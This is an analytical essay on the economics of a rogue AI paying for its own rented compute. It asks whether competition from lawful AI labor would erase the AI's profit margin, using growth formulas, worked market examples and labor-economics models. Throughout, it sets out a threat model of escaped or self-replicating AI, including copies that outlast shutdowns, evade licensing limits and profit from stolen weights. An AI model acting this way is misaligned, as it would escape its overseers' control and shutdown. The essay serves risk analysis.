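# Whether abundant legitimate AI labor would erode a rogue AI's earning margins

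## What a rogue AI would have to earn

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of any person or organization and pursues its own ends. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment of AI risks, covers scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control", according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Without an owner, a rogue AI would have to earn the money to pay for the computer chips it runs on. If it sold legitimate work, it would compete with companies' own AI workers. One argument is that this competition would leave it little or no money to fund its growth.

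*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a group of abilities that includes earning money. A system has these abilities to the extent that it can make money (the paper's examples are freelance work and cybercrime), spend it on more computing power, install itself on new machines and improve itself there, and drop a failing strategy. The list does not include breaking out of a developer's computers. A later survey, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), adds that once copies multiply and vary, the ones that make money more efficiently will crowd out the rest.

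### Why rent makes income a condition of survival

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. To produce a sentence or a line of code, a computer has to load the weights and do an enormous amount of arithmetic with them, usually on GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI runs). This processing power is usually called compute. An AI could in principle own its chips, but it would then also need a building, a power contract and someone to install the hardware. To rent compute, it would need only an account with money in it.

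An AI running on rented machines would need a steady income to keep running. Runpod, a company that rents out GPUs, sells prepaid credit, charges for machines by the second and updates the bill every five minutes. A customer can start with as little as $10 and needs one hour's credit to launch a machine, but when the credit reaches $0, every running machine stops. Data on a machine without separate network storage is permanently lost. Data on network storage survives for a while, but the storage fees continue, and Runpod may eventually delete the data if nobody pays them. A human business that runs out of money still has people who can look for other work, whereas an AI that runs out of money on its last rented machine stops running unless someone restarts it from a saved copy.

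Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, built a small model of this predicament. Their EternalSeedBox is rule-based software that doesn't use an AI model to make decisions. Each copy runs on a rented server, shares freely licensed videos and holds a Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours it checks its funds and either extends its lease, pays for a new server with a copy of itself on it, passes its remaining money to a richer copy before expiring, or does nothing. In a simulation, the first copy started with €10,000 and had no income. The fleet grew to 33 servers, with all new servers added in the first 25 days. The first server expired on day 49 and the last on day 153.

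The budget explains that result. A server costs €98 for 30 days, so €10,000 buys roughly 100 server-months however one divides them, and 33 servers with a median life of 90 days come to 99 server-months. Without income, copying can only spread the money over more machines and use it up sooner. In a second run, the fleet kept about 40 to 80 servers for most of 510 days, but only because the simulation paid each server an invented income of ten times its rent. Dogariu and Pouwelse leave open how a real fleet would get users to pay, so their work is good evidence that software can rent servers and copy itself, but no evidence that it can earn money.

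### The $1-an-hour test

In May 2024, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris proposed a simple test of whether an AI could earn $1 an hour, continuously and without help, if a GPU costs $1 an hour. If it can, Segerie argued, something like an exponential process begins, though the number of AIs would probably level off.

A rogue AI that earns exactly $1 using a GPU that costs $1 to rent can keep that GPU but can't rent a second one. To grow exponentially, it has to earn more than $1, and how much more matters a great deal.

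Some definitions make this exact. Take as the unit of work whatever the AI does with one GPU in one hour. The price *p* is what a buyer pays for that unit. The cost *c* is the AI's full cost of supplying it. The margin is the difference between them as a share of the cost:

margin = (*p* − *c*) / *c*

Dividing by the cost is more useful here because the result is also the rate at which the AI can grow, though accountants more often divide by the price. When *p* equals *c*, the margin is zero and the AI breaks even, so it can keep running but cannot expand.

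The word "full" in the definition of cost does a lot of work. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the break-even condition for a self-funding AI as

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

where E[*R*] is the revenue the AI can expect over some period, such as a week, and the right-hand side adds up its costs over the same period. Inference means running the model. Tools are outside services the AI pays for, cloud covers rented servers and storage, transactions are the fees for moving cryptocurrency, and retries are the money wasted on failed attempts. (For an AI that runs its own weights on rented GPUs, the first and third terms are largely the same bill and should be counted once.)

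Retries are the easiest cost to overlook. Suppose a GPU costs $1 an hour, tools and fees add 10 cents, half of all jobs fail, and buyers pay only for the ones that succeed. Each paid hour of work then takes two attempts, which cost $2.20. An AI that charges $2 an hour, twice its GPU rent, loses 20 cents on each paid hour. Its margin is −9% of its costs, and it will eventually run out of money. Segerie's dollar therefore has to include everything the AI spends per paid hour of work, not just GPU rent.

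### How a margin turns into growth

Suppose the AI spends all its income on compute. Let *K* be its capacity in some payment cycle, counted in units of work. It pays *c* for each unit and sells each one for *p*, so at the end of the cycle it holds *pK*. At a cost of *c* per unit, that money buys *pK*/*c* units for the next cycle. Capacity therefore multiplies by *p*/*c* each time round, and after *n* cycles

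*K*(*n*) = *K*(0) × (*p*/*c*)^*n*

Capacity has doubled when (*p*/*c*)^*n* equals 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

doubling time in cycles = ln 2 / ln(*p*/*c*)

With monthly cycles and a start of 100 GPUs, the rule gives these results:

| Income per $1 of cost | Margin | What happens to capacity | GPUs after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 100% | doubles every month | 409,600 |
| $1.05 | 5% | doubles in about 14 months | 180 |
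| $1.00 | 0% | stays the same | 100 |
| $0.95 | −5% | shrinks by 5% a month | 54 |

The top row is the scenario that frightens people, and the second is a slow business. Only 95 cents of income separate them.

The doubling time is also far more sensitive to changes in earnings near break-even than at higher margins. A drop from $2.00 to $1.97 earned per dollar spent lengthens it by less than a day, while a drop from $1.05 to $1.02 lengthens it from 14 months to 35. An argument that competition trims the price of AI work by a few percent would therefore be unimportant if rogue AIs earned $2.00 per dollar spent, but would nearly settle the matter if they earned $1.05.

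Growth also depends on how often the AI can reinvest its earnings. An AI that reinvests a 5% margin every week would multiply its capacity more than twelvefold in a year, compared with 1.8-fold if it did so every month. Because it pays for rented compute continuously, the length of each cycle depends on how long a job takes and how quickly the buyer pays. Short jobs with instant payment would therefore let the AI grow much faster than long contracts at the same margin.

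### Surviving, growing and gaining ground

An AI survives if *p*/*c* is at least 1 and grows if *p*/*c* is above 1. Even if it grows, it may not gain on anyone else, because the rest of the world is growing too.

A rogue AI would need only a small margin to grow as fast as the world economy. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's forecast for 2026 as 3.1%, which an AI with monthly cycles would match at a margin of about 0.25%. Keeping up with the AI industry would take a much larger margin. Compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to *Data Insights*, a collection of short analyses by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. An AI would need a monthly margin of 8.3% to match that growth if the cost of compute stayed fixed. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, or about 12% a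 month, and OpenAI's is growing threefold, or a little under 10% a month.

By this measure, the $1.05 AI is falling behind even though it grows 80% a year. Its share of the world's AI compute would shrink by about 30% in a year.

That calculation assumes the cost of compute stays constant, which understates how fast the AI could grow. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices fell in step and the AI kept its 5% margin, each dollar it earned would buy about 3% more processing power each month, on top of the growth from the margin. A margin of just under 5% a month would then be enough to keep pace, and the $1.05 AI would roughly hold its share. Rental prices may not follow the price of new chips that closely, especially when compute is scarce, so the real threshold is probably between 5% and 8%.

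How much a rogue AI would have to earn depends on the threat being considered. *The AI Risk Spectrum* stresses that shutting down servers would no longer stop a system that could replicate reliably, and to pose that threat, a rogue AI may only need to earn enough to survive. To rival the large AI companies, it would have to earn more than that, and keep doing so.

A rogue AI needs more income to survive if people are trying to shut it down. Qu and colleagues distinguish an AI that funds itself from one that can also persist by copying itself, which has to start new copies faster than others take the old ones down. If hosts and authorities shut down a tenth of the AI's machines each month before they have earned anything, the growth rule becomes 0.9 × *p*/*c*, and the AI needs about $1.11 of income per $1 of cost to maintain its capacity.

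### What the rule takes for granted

The growth rule assumes that the AI sells all its capacity. A GPU costs the same whether or not anyone buys its work, so an AI that charges $2 per $1 of cost only breaks even if it sells half its GPU hours, and shrinks if it sells 45%. It is also harder to find customers for 409,600 GPUs than for one, at the same price, a year later. Exponential growth describes the early period, when the AI is a tiny seller in a big market, which is presumably why Segerie expected a plateau.

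It also assumes that payment arrives. Dogariu and Pouwelse ran into this problem by accident when their simulated Bitcoin network lost about half of all transfers, which is one reason they set the invented income so high. A real rogue AI would also have trouble collecting payment. As Qu and colleagues point out, an AI has no identity as a natural person and would struggle to use ordinary banks, so it would depend on services that take cryptocurrency. It could hardly sue a customer who refused to pay. If a share of the bills goes unpaid, *p*/*c* falls by the same share, so a 5% margin would disappear if about 5% of the bills went unpaid.

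The AI also has to be able to spend what it earns. Runpod limits a new account to $80 an hour by default and raises the limit as the account builds up a history. At $1 per GPU-hour, $80 rents 80 GPUs. If the limit never rose, an AI that began with one GPU and doubled every month would reach it in a little over six months, and would then need a second account or another provider. Such limits slow growth more than they prevent it, and they slow the fastest-growing AIs most.

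All of this assumes that somebody pays for the compute. An AI on hijacked machines has no rent to cover, so the amount it has to earn is different.

The largest assumption is that *p* and *c* stay constant. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a forum essay, describes a scenario in which an openly published AI agent can cover its compute costs and make a modest profit, and copies of it then flood the internet. One reader replied that such an agent would not last, because any firm could start its own AI worker for less than the agent pays to stay running. If that is right, the profit would disappear at about the time it became possible, since the same advance that makes a rogue AI employable also makes lawful AI workers employable. What happens to *p*/*c* when lawful operators sell the same work?

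## The argument that competition removes the margin

A commenter replying to Segerie's *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), the post that proposed the $1-an-hour test, argued that companies would capture the earnings first. If an AI can earn enough to pay for its own compute, it can presumably earn a bit more, and a human owner could keep the difference as profit. Somebody would therefore start a company selling AI services and use the income to rent more compute and run more copies. The company would let the AI learn from its results in ways that raise profit, and would hand it some of the tedious work of setting up servers. The AI would then be doing much of what a self-replicating rogue AI would do, except that staff could still switch off a copy that misbehaved. The commenter called this "non-autonomous replication and adaptation".

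Such companies would keep expanding as long as an extra copy earned more than its compute cost. Their expansion would push down the price of AI services, push up the price of compute, or both, until an extra copy earned only enough to cover its compute. A rogue AI would then have no profit to fund its growth.

The companies are likely to come first because a person can open the bank account, prove an identity and step in when the AI gets stuck, whereas a rogue AI has to manage without that help. A model may therefore be able to make money for an owner before it can support itself.

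The 2026 reply to *The Agentic Clusterfuck* predicted that firms could start AI workers for less than a lone agent pays to stay running. It added that the value of labor is relative, so an AI's earnings depend on how it compares with the other workers a buyer could hire at the time, not on what its abilities would have earned a few years earlier. Another commenter illustrated the point with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Someone with access to GPT-3 in 2011, when the nearest alternative was a crude program that guessed each word from the few before it, could probably have become a millionaire. Anyone who built a business on GPT-3 today would lose it to competitors with the same idea and a current model.

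In the 2024 version of the argument, the price of AI work falls only to the cost of compute, so a rogue AI breaks even. In the 2026 reply, lawful firms charge less than the rogue AI's own costs, so the rogue AI eventually stops running. This stronger conclusion also assumes that being rogue is expensive.

### The four premises

The 2024 commenter described the step from competition to equal prices as a standard economic argument and didn't spell it out. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

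1. Sanctioned AI labor, meaning work by AI systems that companies or people run openly and lawfully, can do the same jobs as the rogue AI.
2. Entry is free, so anyone who sees a profit can start supplying the same service.
3. Buyers choose on price.
4. The rogue AI's costs are no lower than those of its lawful competitors.

As long as the price of AI labor is above its cost, someone can profit by renting another GPU and selling the work it does (premises 1 and 2). Suppliers have to charge less to find customers for the extra work and pay more to get GPUs, until running another copy would earn nothing extra. A rogue AI that charges more than the going price loses its customers (premise 3), and at the going price it has nothing left after paying for compute (premise 4).

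Other writers reach similar conclusions about AI work without considering rogue AIs. In *AI will be massively deflationary*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), argues that someone who digs holes with a tractor can't charge what laborers used to earn, because other people have tractors too, and competition lowers the price to the real cost of digging by machine. geohot expects the same for most knowledge work. *unit economics vs the singularity*, a forum post about AI companies' finances, applies the rule that the price of a commodity approaches its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. For AI, that is the cost of running the model.

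### A worked example

Take a market in which demand for AI work follows

*P* = 100 − *Q*

Here *P* is the price in dollars of one unit of work, and *Q* is the total number of units, in millions, that all suppliers sell in a month. A unit is still whatever an AI does with one GPU in one hour. The first buyers have very valuable work for the AI to do, and to sell more, suppliers must lower the price to reach buyers whose work is less valuable.

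The cost of compute follows

*C* = 10 + 0.2*Q*

A few suppliers can rent GPUs for a little over $10 an hour. As more of them want GPUs, they bid against each other, and the rent goes up for everyone. (Compute is the only cost in this example, and the dollar amounts are invented.)

When suppliers sell 20 million units a month, the price is $80 and compute costs $14. Every GPU-hour brings in $66 more than it costs, so companies rent more:

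| Units sold per month (millions) | Price of a unit | Compute cost of a unit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $80 | $14 | 471% |
| 40 | $60 | $18 | 233% |
| 60 | $40 | $22 | 82% |
| 70 | $30 | $24 | 25% |
| 74 | $26 | $24.80 | 5% |
| 75 | $25 | $25 | 0% |

Each extra million units narrows the gap by $1.20, because services become $1 cheaper and compute becomes 20 cents more expensive. The gap starts at $66, so 55 million extra units close it.

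The last few rows show that at 60 million units, when the market has reached 80% of its final size and the price of AI work has halved, a rogue AI that reinvests everything still multiplies its capacity by 1.8 in every payment cycle. Its margin doesn't fall to 5% until suppliers are selling 74 million of the eventual 75 million units. So competition removes the margin only if there are so many sanctioned AI workers that almost nobody can make money by adding another.

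The balance between the two channels depends on how easily the supply of compute can grow. Suppose chips are scarce and the cost of compute follows *C* = 10 + 2*Q* instead. Entry then stops at 30 million units, where the price and the compute cost are both $70. A rogue AI would earn $70 an hour for its work but pay all of it to the owners of the GPUs. If compute were available in any quantity at $10, entry would continue to 90 million units and the price would fall to $10. The rogue AI breaks even in both cases, so the price of AI work is a poor guide to its prospects unless we also know the price of compute.

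People may want practically unlimited amounts of intelligent work, in which case the price need not fall, but competition could still remove the margin by raising the price of compute. Suppose buyers will take any quantity at $80 an hour. With the original compute costs, suppliers keep renting GPUs until those also cost $80 an hour, which happens at 350 million units. That takes nearly five times as much supply, though, and a rogue AI could earn a lot in the meantime.

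Dearer compute also shrinks whatever the AI has already saved. A million dollars buys about 71,000 GPU-hours at $14 and only 40,000 at $25.

Competition can remove the margin even if total spending doesn't fall. geohot expects that if holes become ten times cheaper to dig, people will spend about a tenth as much on them, since there are only so many uses for holes. But in the example above, monthly spending on AI work rises from $1.6 billion at 20 million units to almost $1.9 billion at 75 million, and the margin still falls to zero.

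### What "zero" means for a company with investors

Real companies would stop expanding slightly before the price fell to the cost of compute, because they have to pay their investors a return. If investors want 10% a year and a supplier pays for compute a month before being paid for the work, the price has to stay about 0.8% above the cost of compute.

A rogue AI has no investors to pay, so it could keep that 0.8% a month. Reinvesting it would let the AI grow by 10% a year and double in about seven years, roughly like an ordinary business that reinvests its profits. To keep pace with the AI industry, it would need to grow by roughly 5% to 8% a month.

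Quick jobs wouldn't help the rogue AI grow faster, because investors in lawful companies gain from fast payment too. If their money comes back in a week, they will accept a markup of about 0.2%, and competition would push the markup down to that level. The AI would again grow by about 10% a year.

### Cheaper than a human

*Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), a forum essay, supports the opposite view. It discusses AI agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act on a computer over long periods. A few small text files define each agent, so it can copy itself by uploading those files to another server and starting the program there. It will probably need money eventually. The essay predicts that such agents will generally be economically competitive at tasks they can do, because they can afford to work for much less than a human.

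This is right about competition with humans. Suppose a human also charges $80, the price at 20 million units, for the same work. An AI that pays $14 for compute could charge $40, half the human rate, and still take in nearly three times what it spends on each job.

But a lawful company's AI also pays $14, and its owner can offer the work for $39. By the time suppliers are selling 75 million units, the price is $25. At that price, an AI costs less than a third as much as the human and still makes no profit. An AI can get hired by being cheaper than a human, but its profit depends on what competing AIs charge. The gap between human wages and compute costs also attracts lawful companies, and the bigger it is, the harder they will try to enter the market.

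The agents in the essay would be in a weak position against other AIs in any case. By default they pay an AI company each time they use a model instead of running their own. Their costs therefore include that company's markup, while a lawful business can buy the same service at the same price or get a volume discount. According to the essay, some providers offer free servers, which would help, but anyone else can use those too.

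A reader of *Personality Self-Replicators* added that once a niche can support a few of these agents, they will fill it to its carrying capacity, because copying takes so few resources. Each copy is a new supplier, so a rogue AI that found profitable work and multiplied would eventually push down the price of that work, even if no company noticed the opportunity.

### If sanctioned AIs can't do the same work

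The argument doesn't apply to a job that only the rogue AI can or will do, whether because it is more capable than anything on sale or because lawful operators refuse the job. The rogue AI could then charge up to what the job is worth to the buyer, and cheap sanctioned labor in other lines of work would make little difference.

A lead in ability would be hard to keep. If the rogue AI is a stolen or escaped copy of a commercial model, the developer is probably already selling identical copies, unless the copy got out before release. Other companies would not be far behind. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (Dubach, 2026) reports a July 2026 estimate by Epoch AI that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the most capable closed models by a few months. In a few months, though, a rogue AI could still go through several payment cycles and grow a great deal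 at the margins in the top rows of the table.

### If entry isn't free

Suppose a licensing rule limits lawful suppliers to 60 million units a month. The price is then $40 and compute costs $22. License holders and an unlicensed rogue AI both earn a margin of 82% over cost.

The rogue AI's growth would still have a limit, because adding copies lowers the price and makes compute more expensive. The margin falls to zero when the market reaches 75 million units, of which the rogue AI supplies 15 million, or a fifth. When lawful suppliers are held back, a rogue AI can meet the demand they leave unmet.

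A shortage of chips and a limit on who may sell AI work might both be called a slowdown, but they affect a rogue AI's margin differently. If the world can supply only 60 million GPU-hours a month but anyone may rent them, suppliers of AI work bid the rent up to $40 per GPU-hour and nobody earns a margin. A limit on who may sell AI work does help a rogue AI, provided it can get around that limit itself.

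Entry could also fail in a more ordinary way, with a few companies owning the good models and keeping their prices high. *unit economics vs the singularity* compares AI companies with subscription software firms, which typically keep 20–30% of their revenue as operating profit because customers find it expensive to change provider. That is 25–43% of costs. At those margins, a rogue AI would double in two or three cycles, so it matters a lot whether AI work ends up priced like subscription software.

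The post argues that leading AI companies won't keep their margins, since customers can easily switch between them. A leading company has to offer either the cheapest model or the best one, and staying best is difficult because competitors can distill its model, meaning they train their own on its outputs. If distilled models perform about as well, competition will bring prices down to the cost of compute. The argument depends mostly on that condition. If distilled models are always slightly worse and buyers will pay a lot for a slightly better model, the leading companies could keep their margins for years.

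### If buyers don't choose on price

Buyers also care about things other than price, and most of these would make things worse for a rogue AI. They may want a contract and somebody to sue if the work goes wrong. If they demand a 20% discount from an anonymous seller, the rogue AI gets $20 for work that costs it $25, and its capacity shrinks by a fifth every cycle.

Loyal customers can keep a supplier's price above cost, as they do in subscription software. But to benefit from this, the rogue AI would have to win loyal customers from established companies while hiding what it is. Dubach also points out that when competing models are only a few months behind, buyers can wait, switch or split their work between suppliers, which makes loyalty harder to build.

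### If the rogue AI has lower costs

This premise looks the most doubtful, because a rogue AI can avoid several costs that a lawful company has to pay. For example, a commenter in a separate forum discussion noted that companies have to cover the cost of training the model through what they charge for AI labor, whereas an escaped AI would not.

If lawful suppliers in the example also pay the model's developer $6 per unit of work, they stop expanding at 70 million units, where the $30 price just covers $24 for compute and the $6 fee. A rogue AI with its own copy of the weights pays only for compute, so it earns a margin of 25% over cost. It would double in about three cycles while its lawful competitors broke even.

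Unlike a license limit, a cost advantage still helps the rogue AI after it has filled a gap in the market. The rogue AI can keep cutting its price and taking customers from lawful suppliers, who can't match it without losing money. The developer can respond by cutting its fee, since it has already spent the training money and would rather charge less than lose the business. But if it can never charge a fee, it may not be able to pay for the next model.

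An agent that buys its model through a company's ordinary service pays the same $6 as everyone else and makes no profit. Therefore, only an AI that has its own weights can save on training, and if those weights are public, lawful suppliers can use them for free too.

A rogue AI would also have extra costs, partly because it would operate at a small scale. The newsletter Latent Space summarizes a cost analysis of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from China. Loading the model takes around eight high-end GPUs, and serving many customers efficiently may take 64 or more with very fast connections between them. A rogue AI as large as Kimi K3 would have to pay for about eight GPUs before it earned anything, and would then compete with companies that get more work out of each chip.

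Small differences in cost decide whether the rogue AI grows or shrinks. If its costs are 10% below everyone else's when the price reaches $25, it has a margin of 11% and its capacity doubles in under seven cycles. If they are 10% above, it loses 9% of its capacity each cycle, halving in a little over seven. The 2026 reply's prediction that a lone agent would die out depends on the agent's costs being higher than everyone else's, which nobody in these discussions measured.

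### More GPUs on the other side

In *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum comments, Hjalmar Wijk accepts part of this argument, even while thinking that shutting down every rogue AI operation might be quite tough. Wijk would find it surprising if rogue agents could compete with legitimate actors who have many more GPUs.

A company with a million GPUs doesn't automatically earn more per GPU than a rogue AI with a hundred, just as a small bakery can make as much profit per loaf as a large bakery. Large operators' extra GPUs reduce the rogue AI's margin only if those operators have lower costs, as they may with a model like Kimi K3, or if they use the GPUs to flood the market in which it sells.

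Wijk limits the concession to cases without slowdowns, alignment problems, regulatory obstacles and the like. Each of these could stop lawful companies from supplying more AI workers while a rogue AI carried on, as in the licensing example. If a model escaped and companies held back because they no longer trusted their own models, the escaped copy would face less competition just when people were most worried about it.

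## Who receives the income when AI workers can be copied

In the worked example, competition stopped when a unit of AI work cost $25, the same as the compute needed to produce it. An AI that rented its compute made no profit, but buyers were spending almost $1.9 billion a month. If a rogue AI could end up with some of that money, competition alone would not stop it from growing.

Economists have mostly studied the related question of what happens to human wages once machines can do human work. Their models also cover what an AI can earn, because if a person and an AI do a job equally well, buyers will pay the same for either.

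### How much compute a worker saves

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute, though that amount may be too large to be practical.

Each kind of work has its own conversion rate between people and compute:

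*X* = *L* + *Q*/α

Here *X* is the amount of work done, *L* is the part people do, *Q* is the compute used, and α is the number of units of compute needed to match one unit of human work. Better algorithms lower α until it reaches a final value, while the total supply of compute keeps growing.

Restrepo then distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or delivering goods, must expand for the economy to keep growing, and its value rises without limit if it doesn't. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or design, can stay the same size while everything else grows.

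As compute becomes abundant, it is used for all bottleneck work. If only people did some bottleneck task, the amount of that work would stay roughly fixed while the rest of the economy expanded. Additional work on the task would eventually become valuable enough to justify using compute, however high α was. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

Once compute does a kind of work, a person who does it too saves α units of compute, which can then do something else. If one more unit of compute adds *A* to the economy's output, the person earns

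wage = *A* × α

This is the compute's opportunity cost, meaning what it could have produced elsewhere. *A* is also the price of a unit of compute. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, read the paper as formalizing the idea that even a vastly superior AI would trade with people, because the AI has other things to do.

A toy economy makes the result easier to see. Suppose there are 100 workers and two bottleneck tasks, and output is the square root of *X*₁ × *X*₂. Matching a worker takes one unit of compute in task 1 and four units in task 2. Before AGI, the best plan puts 50 workers on each task. With plenty of compute, all the workers move to task 2, where they save the most:

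| Units of compute | Output | Wage per worker | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before AGI) | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 3,600 | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 39,600 | 10,000 | 1 | 1% |

The wage doubles and then stays constant, because each worker saves four units of compute worth 0.25 each. All income growth after that goes to the owners of compute. Restrepo proves more generally that total wages never fall below their level before AGI, but that labor's share of income still shrinks towards zero.

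### Why a high wage doesn't help an AI that rents

A wage tied to the price of compute can be high if compute is scarce. If an AI would need $200 of compute to match an hour of a person's work, that person can earn up to $200 an hour, even if the AI could do the work perfectly.

An AI doing the same hour of work also gets $200, but it has to pay $200 for the compute, while the person pays nothing to use their own brain. In the notation of the growth rule, the AI's price *p* and cost *c* are both *A* × α, so *p*/*c* is 1 whatever the price of compute.

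The supplementary work that people keep would be even less profitable for a rogue AI. In Restrepo's model, people keep this work only because their wages are below the cost of the compute that would replace them, so an AI that took such a job at the going wage would lose money.

An AI with an outdated model would lose money too. Suppose a new model does the same work with 20% less compute. Competition pushes the price of that work down by 20%, while a rogue AI still running the old model pays as much for compute as before. Its *p*/*c* falls to 0.8, and it loses half its capacity in about three payment cycles.

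These conclusions depend on Restrepo's explicit assumption that markets are competitive and every input earns what it adds to output. Because the model assumes competition, it can't show that competition will remove a rogue AI's margin. It does show that a zero margin is compatible with rising output, high wages and scarce compute, so none of these is a reason to expect that a rogue AI would profit.

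### Replies to Restrepo

In their published *Discussion* of Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute can replace people everywhere. They give the example of sport, which people watch partly because humans are struggling to win. They also show that Restrepo's definition of AGI is stricter than necessary, because growth without human labor only requires compute to do a set of tasks sufficient to keep output growing.

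Their more serious objection is to Restrepo's assumption of constant returns to scale, which means that twice as much labor and compute produces twice as much output. A shortage of rare earth minerals, for example, might limit output regardless of how much compute there is. Restrepo accepts that the wage guarantee can fail if people and AIs compete for another finite resource.

Thompson and colleagues are also less confident than Restrepo that workers will gain. Restrepo compares an economy with no automation to a fully automated one, but today's economy is already partly automated. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

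*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds to Restrepo's model physical work that takes far more compute to automate. Moravec's paradox is that perception and movement, which people find easy, take machines enormous amounts of computation. Workers keep a fixed share of income forever if some essential physical task can never be automated. If automating it takes a huge but finite amount of compute, their share eventually goes to zero, as in Restrepo's model.

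Bara adds to Restrepo's model the possibility that α stays infinite or that the supply of compute stops growing. Bara presents this as dropping the assumption that all tasks cost the same to automate, but α already differs from task to task in Restrepo's model.

In Bara's numerical example, compute takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. Those dates depend heavily on the assumption that compute grows by 22% a year. At the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI found, they would be about 2.4 and 19 years. Between the two dates, people would earn a good share of income from physical work. A rogue AI without robots couldn't compete for that income, and the cognitive work it could sell would already be priced at the cost of compute.

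*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead argues that growth depends less on the cost of automation than on the cost of having people check the results. People would then earn money by setting goals, verifying work and accepting liability for it.

If that is right, buyers would have another reason to demand a discount from a rogue AI, since they would probably need to check an anonymous seller's work more carefully than a known company's.

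### Hanson's copied lawyers

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion decades earlier in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), by thinking about copied human minds. He imagines that people learn to scan a brain and run it on a computer before they know how to program an intelligent machine. Such a copy, which he calls an upload, could work as soon as it started running, without growing up or going to school.

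Hanson describes an upload who works as a contract lawyer and will agree to be copied again as long as the new copy can earn enough for a life worth living. If lawyers' wages are above that minimum, someone can lend the money for the copy's hardware and be repaid from the copy's wages. Copying continues until the wage is close to the minimum. The wage would fall even if most uploads refused to be copied, because a few willing ones can supply the whole market.

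This explains who creates the additional workers that Restrepo's model assumes, and why. It also applies to the argument about rogue AIs, since a rogue AI willing to work for no more than the cost of compute is the sort of worker that drives wages down.

In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson later predicted that the wage would fall to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus each copy's share of the training cost, plus an extra payoff large enough to get at least two productive copies to compete for the job.

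The cost of training matters because a rogue AI with its own weights wouldn't have to pay it. If a model costs $600 million to train and its copies do 100 million units of work, each unit has to bring in $6 to cover training. If they do 6 billion units, each has to bring in only 10 cents. The advantage of not paying for training therefore shrinks as the number of sanctioned AI workers grows, unless training costs grow just as fast.

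The extra payoff depends on how hard it is for rivals to catch up. In a mailing-list reply headed *Re: No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads*, Hanson (2000) agreed that copied labor would eventually cost about as much as its hardware and energy, but only after enough competitors had entered. The first company to succeed could charge more while its intellectual property was hard to imitate.

### How low human wages could go

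Hanson's formal model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* predicts much worse outcomes for wages than Restrepo's. Machines raise human wages as long as they do few jobs. Once they do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices and may end up too low for a human to live on. In Hanson's numerical example, computer prices halve every two years, but the economy doubles every 18 months, so people who own a fixed share of its capital get richer.

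Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, get either result depending on how complex human work is. They rank tasks by the amount of computation each requires and assume that machines take over the least demanding tasks first. Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the building of machines. While there are still enough tasks that only people can do, labor is scarce and more machines make it more valuable. Past a certain point of automation, people and machines become interchangeable at the margin and earn the same return.

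That point can come well before full automation. With equal amounts of capital and labor, it comes when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labor, it comes at 91%, and in the paper's illustration total wages start falling when machines can do about 83% of tasks and drop by roughly 85%.

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

| Assumption about human work | What happens to wages |
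|---|---|
| Some tasks are always too complex, and machines take over the rest slowly | rise indefinitely |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail remains | collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Adding a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, makes wages fall in the end even if machines can never do every task.

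Matthew Barnett made the most pessimistic case, arguing in an article for Epoch AI that AGI could push human wages below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to survive. Barnett treats AGI as an enormous increase in the number of workers. With so many AIs doing nearly everything useful, one more worker adds very little, so the wage is tiny. Better technology can raise wages for a while, but Barnett expects that progress to run out eventually. The article is only about wages, and Barnett is fairly optimistic that people could live well on investments, welfare or charity.

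The economist Philip Trammell attributes the difference between these forecasts to their assumptions about returns to scale. Even if AIs can replace people perfectly, adding more of them doesn't lower wages if doubling all labor and machinery doubles output. Wages fall if returns are decreasing, meaning each addition produces less than the one before. For example, suppose output is the square root of the total number of workers and robots. One person's marginal product is then 0.25 alongside three robots, but only 0.05 alongside 99.

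Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation for now, because natural resources account for only a small share of income. Wages could still fall if companies moved capital from tools that help people to fully automated production. Trammell also disputes the level at which wages settle in Korinek and Suh's model, because it depends on an arbitrary choice about which parameter stays fixed as machines become perfect substitutes for human labor.

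Barnett and Trammell disagree less than it seems. Barnett, who wrote the subsistence article, replied in the comments that the two sets of conditions were almost exactly the same, and that the remaining question was how likely they were. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* also finds that wages rise after full automation in the simplest models, but accepts that they could fall to zero.

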